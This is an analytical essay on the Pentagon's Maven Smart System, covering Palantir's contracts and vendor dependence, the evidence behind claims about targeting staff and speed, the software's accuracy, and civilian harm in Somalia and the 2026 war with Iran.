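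Larger sums were already on the way when Probasco wrote. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that in May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract, worth up to $480 million, to extend MSS to thousands of users. The work would initially cover five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a function such as transport. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 because it expected more demand, according to DefenseScoop (2026). A ceiling limits what the government may spend but does not oblige it to spend that much, so companies still lacked the commitment Probasco had asked for.

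On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered in a memo to Pentagon leaders that MSS become a program of record by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. He wrote that this would provide "the stable funding and resourcing necessary" to develop and use the system, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The memo also gave the Army responsibility for all Maven contracts and required oversight to move from NGA to CDAO within 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

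Meanwhile, the number of people using Maven grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to Pentagon official James Mazol (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Mazol linked the growth to the war with Iran and said that the system was spreading to all the commands and to the National Guard Bureau. He did not say how often these people used it or what for. The total therefore shows that the Pentagon has distributed MSS far beyond the corps's small targeting cell, but not how much each unit relies on it.

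The administrative change was less smooth. In April, DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) called the deadline ambitious. By August the programme had a new director, Colonel Molly Solsbury, who had worked on the original Scarlet Dragon exercises as the corps's chief data officer. But DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) quoted a Pentagon official that month as saying the department "is continuing to evaluate programmatic options" for command software, with value for the taxpayer in mind. The article added that some sources questioned what the CDAO team had achieved so far.

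Eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the transition as ordered by Feinberg rather than completed. The official's August remark would also be odd if the programme were settled. It may have been routine caution, or the Pentagon may have wanted to keep some bargaining power over price.

### A coalition or a single supplier

Probasco wanted stable funding for a changing group of suppliers. She thought Open DAGIR, a CDAO scheme meant to bring many vendors' products together, was the start of the library of applications she recommended. By 2026 the stable funding was coming, but the memo tied it to one company's platform. Reuters wrote that the decision "locks in long-term use" of Palantir's technology (*Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, carried by The Business Standard).

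Palantir's ownership of the core software makes it harder for the government to change suppliers. Cukor agreed that Palantir would keep the intellectual property in its platform and the government would keep whatever it configured on top, according to *Project Maven*, an online encyclopaedia article. This was reasonable for an experiment, since it let Maven use a mature product without paying to own it. But Maven now has more than 100,000 users, and a new supplier would have to rebuild the platform before the government could use much of what it owns.

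The alternatives to MSS are also disappearing. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that MSS has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data. This is partly what the corps set out to achieve, and sharing one map brings some dependence on its supplier. But it leaves the Pentagon with fewer systems to fall back on if Palantir raises its price or the software fails.

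Part of the coalition remains around the platform. The corps still invites companies to its exercises, and dozens tested drone defences with it in August 2026. Detection algorithms can still come from several suppliers. But new entrants may find the next stage harder than the first, which SUNet eased. Mazol said that the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres to train AI models on classified data and is short of secure computing power. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund government-owned, contractor-run data centres under a programme called AI Arsenal. Until it has enough of them, small companies may have to wait for computing time.

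Dependence can also arise inside the platform, as a 2026 dispute over Claude showed. Claude is a large language model, software that reads and writes text, made by the AI company Anthropic. *Pentagon locks in Palantir Maven as permanent military AI system* (2026), a news summary from March, reports that Maven relied on Claude, but that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought ethical limits on autonomous weapons. The label was in place while the Pentagon was making MSS permanent.

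Google decided to leave Maven, whereas Anthropic wanted conditions on how the military used its model and the Pentagon objected to them. In both cases the government needed a supplier whose views on weapons it could not control, and no form of contract removes that problem. The best protection is the one Maven had in its early years, when ECS kept rival vendors working on the same task and could drop one without stopping the project. For language models, that would mean paying for at least two that already work inside MSS, with staff who have tested and practised with each. This would cost more in years when the backup isn't needed, and a budget line for the platform would not automatically cover it.

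## Judging the result: staff numbers, accuracy and civilian harm

### Twenty people and two thousand

In her best-known finding, Probasco compares the corps with the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which handled targets likely to move or disappear. She writes that the corps matched this cell's performance "with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell", while the Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". She doesn't define "performance" or say whether all of those staff members belonged to the Iraq cell. She also gives no endnote or figures to support the claim, although the corps had shared data from the system with her team.

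Later writers have reported the staffing result less carefully. In July 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote that "20 warfighters in 2022 accomplished targeting work that had required 2,000 personnel" in 2003. They replaced the 2024 study's "benefitted from" with "required" and added the year 2022, although the study is their only source and gives no year for the result. CSIS quotes the study's wording but links it to the exercises of 2023–2024. The date matters because the software changed every few months, and outsiders cannot tell which version or which exercise produced the result.

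Probasco's figure of 2,000 probably covers the entire staff of the combined air operations centre, the headquarters in Saudi Arabia that ran the whole air campaign. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary of the air war, lists 1,966 people there on 21 March 2003, up from 672 before the war. The campaign involved more than 41,000 sorties in 30 days, including refuelling and transport flights.

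If so, the comparison is between one cell and a whole headquarters. A fairer comparison would either count only the people in the 2003 cell or include the outside analysts, company engineers and satellite operators that the corps's 20 people relied on. The reduction in staff might still be large, but it would be far less than a hundredfold.

The two cells also did different work. Between 19 March and 18 April 2003, the air operations centre ran 156 missions against "time-sensitive" targets, a label it kept for leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. It ran another 686 against "dynamic" targets, which were mobile or otherwise important, by redirecting aircraft already in the air. In total, it ran about 28 missions a day. The corps's cell mostly assigned targets to artillery, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call planning air strikes "significantly more complex" than the Army's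 targeting cycle.

An exercise is easier than a war. The 2003 staff worked for a month against an enemy that moved, hid and shot back, whereas the organisers of Scarlet Dragon placed the targets and knew where they were. A wartime cell also has to work around the clock. If the corps's 20 people had to cover all three shifts, six or seven would be on duty at a time.

The claim is still decent evidence that a small team with good software can process targets quickly, but CSET has begun to treat it as a measurement, which it is not. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that "20 do the work of 2,000" improvements are available in other military work, such as resupplying artillery with ammunition and scheduling air strikes. They also report that much of the data for those jobs sits in spreadsheets and slides that individual units don't share, which is a reason for caution.

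### A thousand decisions an hour

According to Probasco, Army leaders hoped to go much further and have firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, which she explains as "choosing and dismissing targets". The air operations centre ran fewer time-sensitive and dynamic missions than that in a month in 2003.

To make 1,000 decisions an hour, the team as a whole would have to finish one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared the work equally and each decision needed only one of them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. If an analyst had to confirm the target and an officer had to approve it, they would have 36 seconds each. These figures assume that nobody takes a break, answers a question or waits for an image to load. Probasco does not say that the staff would be limited to 20 people, and a larger staff would have more time per decision.

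One worry is that nobody can judge in a minute whether a building has civilians in it. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a group that campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, sees "a tension" between the speed AI offers and the need to assess who lives and works around a target. Spink was speaking about AI targeting in general in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, but the Army's goal is an extreme case of that tension.

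Defenders can reply that not every decision leads to a strike. Many of the 1,000 would be dismissals, and some of those would take only a glance, such as when the software has marked a bus as a tank. Quick dismissals would leave more time for difficult cases. If 900 decisions took ten seconds each, 20 people could give each of the other 100 about ten and a half minutes of one person's time. People also keep the final say. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US Central Command during the 2026 war with Iran, as saying that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

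The reply holds only if the staff can tell easy cases from hard ones and are allowed to slow down for the hard ones. An hourly goal discourages them from slowing down, because difficult cases lower the count and a quick acceptance counts as much as a quick dismissal. The Army could reduce the problem by requiring a minimum review time, or a second reviewer, for any target near civilians, and accepting whatever hourly total results.

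### How often the software is right

The public does not know how often the system currently makes mistakes. The best-known accuracy figures come from Bloomberg's reporting in 2024, which put the software at about 60 percent and human analysts at 84 percent. Both the algorithms and the platform have changed since then. CSIS says that performance has "improved dramatically" but gives no newer accuracy figure.

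Even a current accuracy figure for the algorithm alone would be of limited use, because MSS is meant to work with a person checking it. The useful figure is how often the person and the software together are right when the person is tired and has a minute to decide. Together they could do better than the analyst alone if the software finds things people overlook, or worse if people accept labels they would have rejected on their own. CSIS argues that MSS speeds up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it infers this from users' ability to check the AI's labels, not from a test of how well they do so.

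The staff also cannot rely on the software to flag the labels that need checking. Many classifiers give a confidence score with each answer, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that these scores are often dubious, because a classifier can give a wrong answer a high score.

A correct detection can also lead to a terrible strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a 2019 attack near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. One passenger, Barakat, lost an arm, and his two friends died. He said they were farm labourers going home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

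On Barakat's account, the computer vision correctly detected a vehicle. The mistake was about who was inside, which a score for recognising vehicles would not reveal. The software may also have made that mistake more likely, since the commander might not have known about the vehicle without the detection.

### The war with Iran

The United States used MSS on a far larger scale in the 2026 war with Iran than in the exercises. CSIS reports that the system helped U.S. forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, "a tenfold increase over what was possible in the pre-MSS era". This implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day, but CSIS gives no source for that figure.

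The 2003 records show that coalition forces struck almost 19,900 aim points in Iraq in 30 days, or about 660 a day, without anything like MSS. Most of these strikes were on Iraqi forces in the field or in support of ground troops. Without those strikes, the average falls to about 144 a day, which is much closer to the limit CSIS implies. One target can also have several aim points, so the tenfold increase may be roughly right for planned targets, but it is much too large for everything US forces could hit in a day.

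The first day of a war is also a poor test of how fast a staff can find targets, because planners can prepare the target list long beforehand. MSS could still have helped a great deal by matching weapons to those targets and keeping the list up to date. Later days, when the staff has to find new targets while the enemy moves, would better test what the corps practised. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite a Central Command update saying that the United States had struck 5,500 targets by 11 March.

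Totals like these cannot explain an individual disaster such as the strike on a school in Minab. To establish AI's part in it, investigators would need to know how the site got onto the target list, whether an algorithm or a person proposed it, and what the list of protected sites showed. They would also need to know what the people who approved the strike checked, and how long they had. A platform that records each step should make these questions easier to answer than spreadsheets would. The software could have played a part even if a person signed the order, but the use of MSS in the war does not by itself show that it chose the school.

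Outsiders can rarely get such records. The Pentagon seldom discloses which strikes used AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a news summary of the Airwars research.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars tried to get around this secrecy by comparing two periods in Somalia, where it already kept a record of alleged US strikes. Maven's first algorithms reached an air base there in December 2017, and Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny, except for the last row, which is derived from them.

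| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The number of deaths tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for around 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for around 19. A rise of this size in the share of harmful strikes could easily be due to chance, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine.

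Maven may have contributed to the larger number of strikes, since finding more targets was one of its aims, but a change in the rules for strikes is a strong rival explanation. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened these rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without Maven. Airwars had no similar country with the looser rules but without Maven, so the comparison cannot separate Maven's effect from that of the rule changes.

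It is also unclear how much the forces in Somalia used Maven. The special operators there disconnected the first algorithms for a time, so some of the 153 strikes probably took place without them. That software long predated MSS, so even a clear result from Somalia would be weak evidence about MSS.

The number of civilian deaths is disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. Yet the command's internal documents listed allegations that US and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019 alone. Airwars's minimum estimate is probably closer to the truth than the official count. But if the military's records are this unreliable, its claims about AI's benefits for civilians also need outside checking.

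Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence AI reduced harm in Somalia, still holds despite these objections. The data have too many gaps to show either that Maven was to blame for the deaths or that it saved lives there.

### Whether the tools can protect civilians

A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to Bot Mutiny. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links the company's new emphasis on civilian protection to the challenge it faces in a divided Washington. The claim could be true despite a commercial motive, and Palantir has shown software that could support it.

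One of its tools searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. It always checks the military's global No Strike List and can add other sources, such as phone locations or photographs from aid groups. The added sources matter because the No Strike List can be out of date, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A rushed staff would struggle to check so many sources by hand. Another tool uses AI to detect civilians passing through an area, and the user accepts or rejects each detection.

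But the user decides how far from the target to search, which additional data to include and how many times to run the check. A careful commander could use the software to find a clinic missing from the official list, while one who wanted more strikes could keep the radius small and run the check once. The software makes careful checks easier but doesn't require them, so how well it protects civilians depends mostly on the rules the commander works under.

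David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, supports such tools but doubts they would apply in a war with China, where planners might face thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. An unnamed Pentagon official told the magazine that relying on speed brings "a much higher risk for civilians". If both are right, the checks are most likely to be dropped in the kind of war for which the Army wants 1,000 decisions an hour.

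CSET became more cautious between its two studies. In 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warned that users of these systems may think less critically, trust the computer too much and spend less time cross-checking. They also listed failures of the data and the AI, which operators often have no automatic way to detect. They expect the net effect on civilian harm to depend on how well the software is implemented and how well humans oversee it, which is a fair reading of the evidence so far.

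One concern on their list is that leaders who see how fast these systems work will underestimate how many people, and how much time, difficult judgements still need. CSET's headline claim that 20 people can do the work of 2,000 encourages that mistake. A commander who believed it might cut the staff who would otherwise catch a wrong label or an old address.

### What one success can show about causes

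These doubts about the result also affect Probasco's explanation of why the corps succeeded. If the gain was nearer tenfold than a hundredfold, or came with some loss of accuracy, there is less success for good leadership and flexible contracts to explain.

Probasco also cites earlier research on rapid military innovation that found similar ingredients, including senior backing, flexible funding, close contact with users and mature technology. This research supports her argument, but less strongly than it seems to, because one of the studies is about Project Maven itself and she describes others as studies of successful units. Some of the wider literature covers failures, but she doesn't use it to show that failed projects lacked these ingredients.

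Interviews with participants can show how the work was done, but not what would have happened under other conditions. Computer vision and commercial data platforms improved quickly between 2020 and 2022, so a more typical unit that received the same software in late 2022 might have done nearly as well.

Indo-Pacific Command is the closest thing to a contrasting case. It long resisted Maven, while the corps had a general who wanted it. This fits Probasco's emphasis on leaders, but existing contracts may also have held the command back, so it is unclear how much the commander's attitude mattered by itself.

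The system's spread now makes a better comparison possible. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, every combatant command had licences for MSS by early 2026, but probably few had spent years running exercises with engineers present, as the corps had. The Pentagon could give the corps and several of these commands' staffs the same set of simulated targets, including decoys and protected sites, and record how long each took, how many people it used and how many mistakes it made. If the corps did clearly better with the same software, its way of working would explain much of the difference. If the other staffs did as well, units could install the software and skip much of what Probasco recommends.
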